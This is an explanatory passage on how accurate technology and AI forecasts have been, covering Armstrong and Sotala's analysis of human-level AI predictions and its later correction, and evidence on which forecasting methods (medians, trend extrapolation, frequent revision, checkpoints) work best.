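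Computing has historically been one of the easier fields to forecast. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts from 1967 and reported that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He credits steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so the difficulty of forecasting how AI will be used is not new.

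The direction of the errors is more unusual. In Fye's sample, predicted events were as likely to come early as late. Recent forecasts of AI benchmarks have mostly been too low, while the 2022 tournament's forecasts of climate technology were too high. But AI benchmark scores rise together, so the low forecasts may reflect one surprise about language models, repeated across benchmarks, rather than a lasting bias.

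### Older predictions of human-level AI

Predicted dates for human-level AI have a much worse reputation than forecasts about computers, largely because of work by Armstrong and Sotala. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, and gaps of fifty years between them were common.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected this theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that people always predict AI is about twenty years away. They found some support for this, since 21 of 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Predictions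 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column they used recorded how someone arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the entries. An expert who based a prediction on a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

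Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Each group contained few predictions. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner to begin with, so their earlier dates don't show that they know more.

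After the correction, predictions still cluster around twenty years away, at least among AGI researchers and futurists. Alexander similarly suspects that survey respondents give a comfortable number of years regardless of when someone asks. AI Impacts treats the similarity of old and new predictions as weak evidence that new information hardly affects them. It also points out that when predicted dates are widely scattered, many of them must be wrong, but the distribution as a whole can still be informative.

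### What makes forecasts better

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of many forecasts was clearly more accurate than individual forecasts, which fits a large body of earlier research. Taking the median helps less on AI benchmarks, because most forecasters have erred in the same direction. It is still a better choice than picking a forecaster at random, but the median can be wrong even when forecasters are confident.

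The case for starting from a trend is stronger because several kinds of evidence support it. Farmer and Lafond tested trends on thousands of past forecasts, Fye's team found that quantitative methods were best at predicting timing, and individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat simple extrapolation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also found that models were better than expert judgement, though only in case studies. This evidence does not show which trend to use. For a benchmark, the trend should be in log-odds, and when recent and long-run rates disagree, the forecast should cover both.

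Forecasts are more accurate over short horizons almost by definition, and both the cost data and Fye's comparison confirm it. How quickly accuracy declines is less clear. Muehlhauser found the decline in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts smaller than he had assumed, though people often cite the study as proof that forecasts approach chance after five years. Only a few of its ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published in 2005. In the Metaculus tournament on AI, accuracy did not drop with longer horizons. Accuracy over three years had no clear link with views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament, so it does not settle the larger question.

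There is a good theoretical argument for revising forecasts often, but little direct evidence that it helps. If progress is a random walk, the latest value reflects all past shocks, while an old forecast leaves out the recent ones. With 16 years of data, the expected squared error is about 15 times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, so someone who updates every year ends up much closer. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his assumptions at the end of 2025, but he is judging his own forecasts over less than a year. Forecasters can also revise too much when a new measurement is noisy, as Cotra may have done after the result for Claude Opus 4.6.

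New Space Economy recommends intermediate checkpoints for long-range forecasts. Someone making a forecast for 2040 would name results to expect by 2028, 2032 and 2036, and revise the forecast if they failed to appear. This advice is untested, but it addresses a problem that Armstrong and Sotala identified from research on expert judgement. Experts do well when they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who only predicts the year of human-level AI may wait decades to find out.
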